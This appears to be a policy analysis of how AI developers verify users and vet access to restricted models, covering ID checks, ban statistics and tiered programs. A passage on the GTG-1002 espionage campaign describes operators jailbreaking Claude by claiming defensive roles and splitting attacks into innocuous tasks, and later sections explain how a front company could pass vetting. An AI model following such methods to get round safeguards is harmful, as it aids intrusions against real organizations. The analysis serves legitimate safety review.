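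Two further studies also found that violations get through. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* found in 2024 that a search for "girlfriend" brought up several chatbots openly labelled as such, despite OpenAI's ban on romantic companions at the time. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covered 119,274 custom GPTs and found that several of the outside services connected to them collected passwords or other sensitive data that OpenAI barred them from collecting.

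None of these studies repeats the 782-chatbot test, which Rodriguez and colleagues published in the journal *Array* in July 2026. No independent team has yet rerun it on current models and rules. A rerun could give a very different overall figure, because OpenAI's usage policies no longer mention romantic companionship, the subject of the rule chatbots broke most often.

### Why ban counts say little about compliance

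Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months. The latest count, released in July, is almost eight times the previous one (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Rules listed as grounds for action | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | Usage policy | Anthropic, February 2025 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage policy | Anthropic, August 2025 |
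| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported-region rules | Anthropic, January 2026 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported-region rules | Anthropic, July 2026 |

The rise could mean that more users broke the rules, that Anthropic had more users, or that it caught a larger share of offenders. The listed grounds also broadened during 2025, and someone in an unsupported country may have done nothing harmful with the model. One operator who automatically opens 10,000 accounts can add 10,000 to the total.

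Anthropic's reports for 2025 don't give the total number of accounts, so readers can't calculate what share it banned. To calculate the violation rate, they would also need to know how many offenders the company missed. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts and correctly bans one million. If that is half of the offenders, 2% of accounts broke the rules, but if it is one in twenty, 20% did.

Appeals are an incomplete measure of how many bans were mistaken. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals. But there were fewer than four appeals for every 100 bans, and some innocent users may have given up or opened another account instead of appealing.

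A count across all accounts also covers the wrong population for a claim about vetted professionals. A developer could ban millions of spam accounts without learning anything about the few thousand customers who can obtain working exploits. A reviewer would need to know how many accounts the developer had approved, how many of those it had examined, and how many of the examined accounts had broken the rules.

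## Verifying the identity of a person or an organization

A customer can accept a usage policy under any name, so a developer that wants to trace misuse to a person or a company has to verify the customer's identity.

### What each step rules out

Suppose the penetration-testing company with forty employees applies for access, and its manager goes through the check on her phone. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides such a check into three steps. The provider collects enough information to single out one person (resolution), confirms that the documents and details are genuine (validation), and confirms that they belong to her (verification).

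The manager photographs her passport, and software looks for tampering, missing security features and an expired date. These checks rule out crude forgeries but not stolen passports, which are genuine. NIST also requires the provider to compare details such as the name and document number with the issuer's records or another credible source. Someone with a good forgery in an invented name should fail this comparison, because no issuer has a record of that person. Checking death records catches people who use a dead person's identity.

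She then takes a live selfie, which software compares with the passport photo to rule out someone using a stolen or borrowed document. Liveness detection checks that a living person is in front of the camera, to rule out a printed photo, a mask or a replayed video. Neither check helps against a forger who has put his own photo on a false document, since his selfie will match it. Only the document check and the comparison with official records can stop him.

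Sanctions screening compares an applicant's name with lists of people and organizations that governments have restricted or warned about. It rules out listed people who apply under their own names, but criminals whom no government has listed will pass. OpenAI already screened new sign-ups this way before it began verifying organizations. It used the identity-checking company Persona and more than 100 lists, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

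Device signals come from the applicant's phone or computer. NIST requires providers to look for connections from blocklisted internet addresses and recommends device fingerprinting, which identifies a machine by its hardware and software. If one laptop has submitted thirty applications under thirty names, the fingerprint can link them. NIST also recommends checking whether the applicant's phone number has recently moved to another device, since a thief may have taken over the number. These signals are circumstantial, since someone who has just bought a new phone can also trigger one.

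The developer can look up a company's registration number in an official register. This rules out a company that doesn't exist, but not a shell company, which a criminal can register legally. An address check can expose a rented mailbox. A reply from the company's email domain shows that the applicant controls an email account there, as long as the developer has confirmed that the domain isn't a lookalike.

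A fraudster could also copy a reputable firm's name, number and address from the public register, so the developer needs to confirm that the manager acts for the company. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* therefore asks some applicants for proof that they are authorized to complete the process.

### What "verified" can mean

NIST defines three identity assurance levels (IALs), and someone who has passed any of them could be described as verified.

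| Level | What the provider does | What NIST intends it to limit |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Checks the applicant's details against credible sources and takes some steps to link them to the applicant | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | Collects more evidence and checks more rigorously that it belongs to the applicant | Also targeted attacks, basic forgeries, stolen documents and simple deception |
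| IAL3 | Has a trained agent deal with the applicant at a physical site, and records a biometric such as a face or fingerprint | Also advanced forgeries, theft and deception |

NIST rates identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. An account with a bank or mobile phone company can count as fair if the company followed formal procedures to confirm the customer's identity. Strong evidence must include a facial image or other biometric and come from an issuer under regular public oversight. For superior evidence, the issuer must also have enrolled the person in an attended session and protected the data with a digital signature.

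OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for a physical government document and sometimes a selfie, and neither claims a NIST level on its help page. An online upload cannot meet IAL3, which requires an on-site session. Both companies reject mobile driving licences and other digital IDs, although NIST accepts digital evidence and lets providers confirm its origin cryptographically. Their checks therefore depend heavily on how well software can judge a photo of a document.

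A safety case that relies on "verified" users should state which evidence the developer collected and which attacks the check can resist. Even IAL3, the highest identity assurance level in NIST's guidelines, would not prove a user's purpose, because the guidelines don't cover decisions about an applicant's suitability.

### OpenAI's Verified Organization scheme

OpenAI introduced its Verified Organization status in April 2025 for developers who wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. Someone from the organization had to present a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI said it introduced the status because a "small minority of developers" were deliberately breaking its usage policies.

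The scheme links one person's ID to an organization but does not check the organization's other members. If the penetration-testing company's manager presents her passport, OpenAI learns nothing about the other thirty-nine employees, any of whom might use the company's access. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, drew the same distinction in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. She also noted that criminals can hijack the log-in of a user who has passed the check.

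Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check costs under $2, so checking all forty employees would cost less than $80. The administrative work would probably be a greater burden, because the company would have to report every new employee and every departure.

The original scheme did provide a named person to hold responsible and a limit on mass registration. Under the 90-day rule, one person could verify about four organizations a year, so an operator who wanted 100 verified at once needed 100 people with acceptable documents. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested further motives, including protecting the models from intellectual property theft and tracing dangerous prompts to real people. These were Forrester's expectations, not reasons OpenAI had given.

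OpenAI has since tightened the limit. Its current rules let a person verify only one account or organization, with no stated option to verify another after 90 days, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. This hinders an operator who reuses the same few identities, but also an honest consultant who administers three companies.

OpenAI now also has a separate business verification, which can include checking business registers or tax records and screening for risk. Some products require this check, some require an individual's ID and some require both. To advertise, for instance, a business must pass business verification, but no individual has to show an ID. A reviewer who reads that a customer is "verified" therefore needs to find out whether OpenAI checked the company, a person or both.

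### Anthropic's checks through Persona

Anthropic also uses Persona, but doesn't ask every user for documents. *Identity verification on Claude* describes a gradual rollout in which Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity and safety checks. The user photographs a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic expects this to take less than five minutes and allows several attempts, since most failures come from poor photos or unsuitable documents.

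Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic may still ban the account if the user has repeatedly violated its policies, has breached its terms, is under 18, or created the account in an unsupported location. The identity documents can supply some of the evidence for a ban, such as the user's date of birth.

Selective checks burden the public less, but they limit what Anthropic can claim. If it required a check for a particular capability, it could say that everyone who reached that capability had passed one, but not that Claude's users in general had. A banned user who opens a new account may also never be asked for documents. Roman Dushkin, the founder of a Russian company, said in Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026) that an employee whom Anthropic had blocked registered again and carried on working.

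That anecdote is relevant to the published example safety case, which assumes that identity checks make it difficult for a banned user to return. This assumption can be true only if new accounts must pass the check before they can use the capability in question.

### How often the checks fail

The US Department of Homeland Security ran the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of independent tests of commercial identity-checking systems. It set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each type of error. The results varied greatly between tasks, according to three Biometric Update articles.

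| Task | Systems tested | Met the threshold for keeping impostors out | Met the threshold for letting honest users through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging documents | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Matching a selfie to a document | 16 | At least 10 | At least 10 |
| Liveness detection without user action (passive) | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Liveness detection with user action (active) | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The systems were weakest at judging whether documents were genuine. The testers used genuine IDs from Maryland and California and fraudulent ones from a government laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of the seven systems met the thresholds for both rejecting genuine documents and accepting fraudulent ones. Another system rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fraudulent ones. Even a system that rejected more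 than 97% of genuine documents accepted over 10% of the fraudulent ones.

Suppose a developer uses the system with the 13.8% rate, and 50 of 1,000 applicants present forgeries of similar quality. The system would accept about 944 honest applicants and seven forgers. More than 99% of the people admitted would have genuine documents, which might satisfy a share claim, but the seven forgers would make an absence claim false.

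Face matching did much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes the set-up of a test with 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone. Five of the 16 systems met all the stricter goals. But impostors usually choose their victims. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's rate of false matches was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the real owner, and that only seven systems kept the rate acceptably low in those cases. Three systems failed to recognize the genuine owner more than half the time.

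Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the best passive liveness detection system accepted 1.7% of the spoofs. One active system accepted none, but it wrongly rejected about 6% of real people, slightly more than the threshold allowed.

We can learn little about synthetic faces from these figures, because the articles give no separate error rate for them. Some attackers bypass the camera and feed a generated image directly into the software. The provider can't easily detect this, because a remote check runs on a device that the applicant controls. NIST added protections against deepfakes and this kind of injection in its latest revision, according to the slides in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4*. A developer would need to run its own tests to find out whether these protections work against current image generators.

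An identity check that combines a document check with a selfie match is at most as strong as its defence against the easier of two attacks. A forger who puts his own face on the document passes the selfie match, so his chances depend mainly on the document check. A thief with a genuine passport passes the document check, so he has to defeat the selfie match. The error rates of the two steps therefore cannot simply be multiplied to show that an impostor has almost no chance.

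Document checks are weaker when a forger can try repeatedly. If a system accepts 5.7% of forgeries and attempts are independent, a forger with ten attempts has a 44% chance of getting through. The chance may be lower because the same document would often get the same result. Still, a limit on attempts matters as much as the error rate for a single attempt, though it conflicts with letting honest users retry after a blurry photo.

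The department kept vendors anonymous unless they identified themselves, so the results don't show how well Persona performs. The results also may not apply to foreign passports. In an earlier round, the department found that performance varied with the state that issued the ID and the phone used. It recommended choosing document systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST has since adopted that recommendation, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. A developer could ask its vendor for results on the documents and phones its applicants use.

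None of these tests covers a person who passes the check honestly and then sells the account. The market price of a verified account would help measure how much protection the check adds, because it reflects the cheapest way sellers have found to get one. A price of $20 would deter far fewer people than a price of $2,000.

### Honest users who lose access

In October 2026, several holders of Russian passports reported that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts immediately after they verified their identity. One of them, a paying subscriber, said he lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic had not confirmed the cause, and its published rules do not list Russian citizenship as a ground for suspension.

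Location explains some cases better than others. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, found that another suspended user had apparently been in Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. A lawyer interviewed by Kommersant saw no campaign against Russians. The lawyer thought they were getting caught in a wider effort against irregular access because many use unofficial payment services and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide their location. This explanation fits the subscriber in New Zealand least well, but nobody has independently verified his story.

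Other reports are evidence against a blanket rule. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentions people who passed with Russian driving licences, though a rule that covered only passports could explain that. In Mosregtoday's *Забанили после загранпаспорта*, a user who worked from Russia through a VPN said Anthropic had restored his account about three hours after he appealed, but he did not claim the passport had caused the ban. People who pass without trouble rarely post about it, so we cannot tell from the complaints how common such suspensions are.

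In August 2026, some people with individual access to Daybreak Blue, a tier of OpenAI's trusted-access program for cybersecurity, suddenly lost it. OpenAI attributes this to a technical issue in its verification process, apologizes and invites those affected to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user wrote that he had held access for more than a month. When he reapplied on the advice of support staff, OpenAI told him that it couldn't verify his identity or that his account was ineligible.

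OpenAI may have wrongly cut off people who qualified, or the original fault may have admitted people who did not qualify, and OpenAI removed them after correcting the process. Its explanation is consistent with both. The difference matters for a safety case because, if the second is true, ineligible users had access to more permissive models for weeks. A reviewer could ask OpenAI how many of the affected users passed when they reapplied, and why the others did not.

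AI companies offer different remedies to users they wrongly refuse. Anthropic lets banned users appeal and invites people who have run out of verification attempts to contact it. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification result or explain the checks behind it, though some applicants can try again. This rule stops fraudsters from persuading staff to approve them, but it also leaves staff unable to correct obvious mistakes. NIST requires providers to have a procedure for resolving problems with fraud checks, and suggests referring difficult cases to trained people who can weigh the risk.

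In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported passing Persona's identity check but still not getting into OpenAI's program. OpenAI may have been right to refuse, since a verified identity doesn't prove a professional need. But unless OpenAI gives a reason, applicants can't tell whether it rejected them because of their work or the software failed.

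Other people are excluded before any identity check. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and says it cannot approve accounts where the program is unavailable. A penetration tester in such a region cannot get access, whatever her record, so she can't use the program to protect her clients' systems as defenders elsewhere can. Developers who count only failed applications will miss people like her who never apply.

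### Objections to handing over biometric data

When OpenAI launched its verification scheme, a developer objected in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* that people would have little recourse if a vendor holding their biometric data went bankrupt or was hacked. A user whose facial data is stolen can't change it the way she could change a password.

Persona stores the IDs and selfies. Anthropic can view them there, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems. Persona encrypts the data and must delete it within limits that Anthropic sets. Anthropic does not train its models on the data and shares it with nobody else unless the law requires it.

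These commitments protect users better against misuse by Anthropic than against a breach at Persona, which stores the images until they are deleted. Anthropic's help page gives no retention period, so users cannot tell how long the risk lasts. The page also states that verification data is used only to confirm who the user is, yet Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention. That may benefit later applicants, but it goes beyond checking the person who supplied the passport.

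OpenAI's main concession is that people who don't pass verification can keep the access they already have. This largely answers the objection for someone who only wants an ordinary chatbot. But a security researcher who needs a restricted model must hand over her documents or work without the model.

BlueDot's concern about linking what people confide in AI systems to a verified name is harder to address, because tracing misuse to a person requires that link. A developer could reduce the privacy risk by storing names separately from conversations and letting staff connect them only during an investigation. It would then have to show that its employees could not bypass the separation.

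## Deciding who has a legitimate professional need

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that relied on Claude Code, its AI coding tool. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

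To get past the model's training against harmful requests, the operators told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive tests. They also split the attacks into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a log-in worked, each of which looked legitimate on its own. They mostly used the same open-source tools as real penetration testers. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained, then spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it found them.

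A role stated in a prompt isn't vetting, because nobody outside the conversation has confirmed it. Anthropic doesn't report that the operators had passed any purpose vetting, so the case isn't evidence that such vetting fails. It is uncertain whether vetting would have stopped them. A reviewer who asked for the targets' written permission would have received either nothing or forged documents. But Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced, and such a group could afford to set up a company that looks like a testing firm.

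An identity check alone would not have helped much, since the operators could all have held genuine passports. After confirming someone's name, a provider still has to check what she does for a living, and even then it won't know what she wants the model for. Purpose vetting uses evidence from people such as employers, examiners and clients, who know more about her work than about her intentions.

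### What Anthropic asks security testers to prove

Anthropic's trusted-access program for cybersecurity is one of the few with a published list of acceptable evidence. In October 2026, the company merged it with Project Glasswing, which had given selected organizations access to its restricted Mythos models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The program now has three tiers. Applicants for the lowest, Defense Access, verify their identity or business, describe their security work, accept the terms and attest to some security controls. Red Team Access, which adds authorized penetration testing, requires much more.

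Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* sets different requirements for different types of applicants for Red Team Access. An in-house red team, whose members attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses, must prove that the organization has a security program, name the team and its lead, and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. The team must also supply certifications, public work or a test report. An established testing firm needs only one proof from a short list, such as an accreditation. A smaller firm with none of those proofs must meet four requirements. Government teams follow the in-house rules but don't have to document a security program.

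Anthropic doesn't rate how hard each item is to fake, so the ratings below are estimates based on who issues the evidence and whether a reviewer can contact the issuer.

| Applicant | Evidence | Checkable or self-attested | Difficulty of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house red team | Cybersecurity section of the latest annual report | Checkable if the report is public | Hard for a well-known company |
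| In-house red team | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report, both from outside auditors | Checkable with the auditor | Easy to forge as a file, hard if the reviewer asks the auditor |
| In-house red team | Paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months | Checkable online | Hard to backdate |
| In-house red team | Team name, lead and approximate headcount | Self-attested | Easy |
| In-house red team | Confirmation that each test has advance approval | Self-attested | Easy |
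| In-house red team | Testers' offensive security certifications, such as OSCP | Checkable with the issuer | Hard to forge, easier to borrow |
| In-house red team | Published research or conference talks | Checkable online | Fairly hard |
| In-house red team | Redacted internal test report | Self-attested | Easy |
| Established firm | Authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws | Checkable in a public list | Very hard |
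| Established firm | Full membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams | Checkable with the association | Very hard |
| Established firm | Recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE catalogue | Checkable in public records | Hard to fake, but a dishonest firm can earn one |
| Established firm | Testing accreditation, such as CREST or CHECK | Checkable with the accrediting body | Very hard |
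| Smaller firm | Business registration at least one year old | Checkable in a public register | Easy for someone who buys an old company |
| Smaller firm | Public information about its testing services | Self-attested, usually on its own website | Easy |
| Smaller firm | At least two testers with offensive security certifications | Checkable with the issuer | Hard to forge, possible to hire |
| Smaller firm | Redacted statement of work or test report from the last 12 months | Self-attested | Easy |
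| Smaller firm | Client reference from the last 12 months, as an alternative to those documents | Checkable if the reviewer finds the client independently | Moderate, since an accomplice can pose as a client |

An in-house team can meet most of the requirements on its list with its own statements. If it submits a redacted report instead of certifications, the only outside evidence may be an auditor's certificate for the company's general security. That certificate is good evidence that the company is real and takes security seriously, but not that it has a red team. The redacted report adds little, because the redactions may cover the details a reviewer could check.

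The established-firm list has the opposite weakness. Every item can be checked, but none concerns purpose. Credit for finding a software flaw shows that someone at the firm is skilled, but a criminal group may have skilled people too. Such credits may also be getting easier to earn. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September 2026 that customers could use Fable 5.1, its generally available model, to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. An applicant could therefore use that model to earn the credential for a restricted tier. Anthropic could reduce this risk by asking for several credits earned over a longer period.

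The strength of the evidence also depends on how reviewers check it. Anthropic asks applicants for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or an issuer's certification page, and for full, dated documents where no link exists. It says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and that the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. It doesn't say how often reviewers contact an auditor or a client. An unchecked certificate is little better as evidence than a self-attestation, so a safety case should report both what reviewers asked for and how often they checked it.

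### Two invented applicants

Suppose two friends leave a bank's security department and start a testing firm. Eight months later they have three clients. One of them holds a recognized certification, while the other has fifteen years' experience and has never taken the exam. Both have found software flaws, but the bank got the credit.

Their firm has none of the proofs on the established-firm list, so the reviewer applies the requirements for smaller firms. Its website describes its services, and one client will give a reference. But the registration is four months too recent and the firm is one certification short, so the reviewer refuses Red Team Access. The friends can keep Defense Access if they qualify for it, although that tier blocks most of the offensive work they sell. They may reapply after seven days, but nothing important will have changed by then.

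A small firm's quickest way into the program may be to find a new flaw and have the credit recorded in the firm's name. It could then apply as an established firm, and neither its age nor its missing certification would count against it. The program is therefore more open to small firms than its small-firm requirements suggest, if they know about this route and have time for unpaid research. The firm would also need separate approval for client work, because a tier by itself covers only what Anthropic defines as internal use, mainly work on an organization's own systems.

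Suppose a criminal group buys a dormant company registered three years ago. It puts up a website offering penetration tests and hires two certified testers, who believe the job is genuine. A business owned by an associate orders a small test, which gives the company a real report and a satisfied client. The company now meets all four requirements without forging any documents. The separate approval for client work wouldn't stop the group either, because it could request access for internal use only and then ignore the limit.

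A reviewer who goes through the list one item at a time would refuse the honest firm and admit the criminals, because the list measures how established a firm is, and a group with enough patience and money can set up an established firm. The list still keeps out people who would not spend months and two salaries on an application, which probably includes most petty criminals, but it is much weaker against a state-sponsored group like GTG-1002.

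The reviewer would be more likely to catch the front company by asking about facts the list leaves out. The company has been registered for three years but has traded for only a few months, and its one client has a business connection to its owner. The two testers, interviewed separately, may be unable to name a customer they didn't meet through their boss. American banks have had to identify the owners of corporate customers under the 2016 rule, and a developer could ask a testing firm who owns it. The organization details Anthropic tells applicants to prepare are the legal name, address and registration number. They don't include owners, although its business verification may go further.

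These extra questions would help the honest firm too. A reviewer who spoke to the bank's head of security could learn in ten minutes that both friends had done this work for years. But interviews take staff time, and Anthropic reports that high demand has already pushed reviews for Red Team Access past their two-week target.

### Why credentials are weaker evidence in biology

A penetration test is legitimate if the system's owner has agreed to it, so a reviewer can at least ask for proof of that agreement. Biology has no equivalent owner whose agreement a reviewer could check. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Similarly, the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.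 Someone who wanted a weapon could do similar laboratory work and call it drug research.

A doctorate in virology shows that an applicant can do the work, but not that she is honest about her purpose, and her skills would make her more dangerous if she were lying. Wybitul's proposal to require government certificates for handling dangerous pathogens is more selective, but someone designing a toxin on a computer may never handle a pathogen and so may not have a certificate.

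OpenAI therefore concentrates on the applicant's institution. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application form for using OpenAI's main models in biology, requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organization's behalf, and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. The form also covers channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees access. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

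The requirement that the purpose fit the institution's mission would exclude a marketing agency that asked for help with virology, but not a malicious researcher at a virology institute, whose stated purpose would fit. The approved uses are also broad, ranging from vaccine development to supervised teaching and the assessment of life-science companies. The safeguard against the malicious researcher is therefore mostly the institution's own supervision, and OpenAI relies on the institution's account of how good that supervision is.

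OpenAI has a stricter application for GPT‑Rosalind, its most capable model for life-science research. It limited access to select enterprise customers when it launched the model in April 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In its *Request access* form, OpenAI asks for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, strong governance and tight control over who can log in. The person who submits the form must also pass a government ID check and supply basic business information. These criteria leave much more to judgment than the evidence for a testing firm, because a reviewer can look up an accreditation in a register but has to decide case by case whether research has a "clear public benefit".

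Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. When the company announced the first participants in September 2026, its Mythos 5.1 model was available only to certain US organizations. Life scientists can now apply through the program for advanced capabilities on the newer model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The program matters to biologists because the generally available Fable models pass research questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model.

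Relying on institutions fails if the institution itself is the danger. In their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programs. Scientists in those programs could have real degrees, real laboratories and an employer ready to vouch for them. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a case in which a grant application called the researchers civilians although the work had links to a military research institute.

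A developer could also let individual scientists sponsor other users. For a discounted subscription plan, Anthropic verifies the head of an academic or nonprofit laboratory, who can then add the lab's researchers. The plan doesn't relax any safeguards, but a developer could use the same arrangement for an access tier. The head of a lab can tell whether a student's questions fit the student's project, which a reviewer at an AI company would struggle to learn from documents. But the arrangement makes the developer depend on one person's judgment, and that person may be careless or complicit.

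Developers can also vet the project instead of the person's credentials. Anthropic awards free credits through its AI for Science program and does a biosecurity assessment of applications to see whether the projects might accelerate harmful uses. For its rare disease research grants, Anthropic says that projects likely to trigger its biology filters may be eligible for exemptions. When an exemption covers a single project, a reviewer can assess that project and later check whether the user's requests fit it. But research changes direction, so an honest scientist may need a new approval every few months.

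Companies that make DNA to order have faced the same problem for longer. In 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services advised them to screen both the customer and the ordered sequence, which they compare with sequences from dangerous organisms. It strongly encouraged them to contact the FBI if they couldn't resolve concerns about an order. Few companies have an established procedure for doing so. Researchers have tested the screening by placing covert orders.

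A DNA synthesis company can assess need more easily than an AI developer in at least one respect, because it receives an order for a particular sequence, to be shipped to a particular address, and can ask why the laboratory needs it. An AI developer that admits a biologist to an access tier is approving questions she hasn't asked yet. Approving access by project would bring the developer closer to the DNA company's position.

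### Who gets left out

Anthropic doesn't admit individuals to Red Team Access, so independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can apply only for Defense Access. A plausible rationale is that a company has employees who might notice a colleague's misuse, assets to lose and a manager whom the developer can call. But many bug bounty hunters do offensive testing, and an individual with twenty credited flaws is ineligible while a firm with one can be considered. The individual could register a company, earn a credit in its name and apply again, but Anthropic would learn nothing new about her intentions.

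OpenAI's biology programs are also for organizations. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. A competent biologist between jobs has no institution to vouch for her, even if she has good reasons for wanting access.

Applicants outside the United States have also had to wait. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 and, after government approval, restored it first to a group of US organizations, DIGIT reported. The evidence accepted for Red Team Access includes CHECK, a British accreditation. But for Specialized Access, which covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, Anthropic reviews every organization with the US government. A foreign testing firm could meet all the technical criteria and still depend on the US government, which has no obligation to it.

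These exclusions matter commercially because access may be a competitive advantage. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described the two companies as a new center of power that helps decide which defenders get the best tools. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its restricted model. Axios also noted that selective access lets the companies earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

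The early history supports part of the charge. The first organizations to get Mythos included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). Anthropic added 150 more in June but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether the choice favoured its business partners. Security vendors have also begun to advertise their access. An executive at one vendor, ArmorCode, told SecurityBrief that verified access lets its teams reason about attacks in as much depth as an adversary.

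It is unclear how large the advantage is. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the total comes from a survey of only some partners, with 33 reports. Without a comparison group of similar organizations that lacked access, we can't tell how many of those flaws the partners would have found anyway.

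The companies respond that clear criteria widen access. Anthropic now publishes its requirements and takes applications, including from smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers. It expects many companies that do defensive work to qualify, and aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also offers $35 million in credits to organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* defends selection itself, arguing that advanced AI should give defenders an advantage and that this requires vetting the partners who receive it.

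This answer is fairly convincing for defensive work, where a firm can now apply without knowing anyone at Anthropic. It is weaker for the higher tiers. Meeting the published requirements doesn't guarantee Red Team Access, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Help Net Security reports that former Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new approval for the models they already used. The companies that Anthropic picked before it published any criteria therefore kept their lead. Objective criteria can also favour large, established companies, which already have annual reports and audited security programs, while a two-person firm has to pay for its certifications.

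Anthropic and OpenAI could let outsiders check their claims about who uses their systems by publishing how many applicants they approve and refuse, broken down by size, country and type of organization. They could also adapt the sponsorship arrangement from biology, so that an accredited testing firm or a bug bounty operator vouches for independent researchers whose work it has seen. This would widen access without relying on researchers' descriptions of themselves, but the developers would have to vet the sponsors.

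## Matching capabilities to access tiers

Once a penetration-testing company has passed vetting, the developer still has to decide which capabilities to give it. Its access tier might let it use the model to analyse malware, write working exploits or attack a power grid's control system in an authorized test. A mistaken approval can do more damage if the tier allows more.

### What a tier changes

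A developer can loosen restrictions for approved users by switching off some of the classifiers around a model, or by giving them a different model that refuses less. OpenAI does both in Daybreak, the current name of its trusted-access program for cybersecurity. It introduced two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue removed the classifiers around GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, and Daybreak Red offered GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a model built on Sol and trained to refuse less.

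OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters and 2.0% without, while GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%. The filters made almost no difference here because Sol itself refused nearly all of these requests. A safety case could therefore rely partly on the model's own refusals for Blue, but not for Red.

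Those refusals may depend heavily on how a user frames the request. In ExploitBench, another test OpenAI ran, an AI agent tries to turn a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. Sol with Blue access outperformed GPT‑5.6‑Cyber at the standard length. Sol, the general model, could evidently develop difficult exploits, and it did so in that setting. A reviewer should ask why it complied there but refused almost every request in the other test, since an attacker with Blue access would try to write requests that look like the benchmark's.

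A developer can also limit what users see. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, uses the restricted Mythos 5 model to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. The customer never prompts Mythos, and Anthropic argues that this carries much less risk than direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model. Claude Security could therefore serve many more people with lighter vetting, although a list of flaws would still help someone who had stolen the code.

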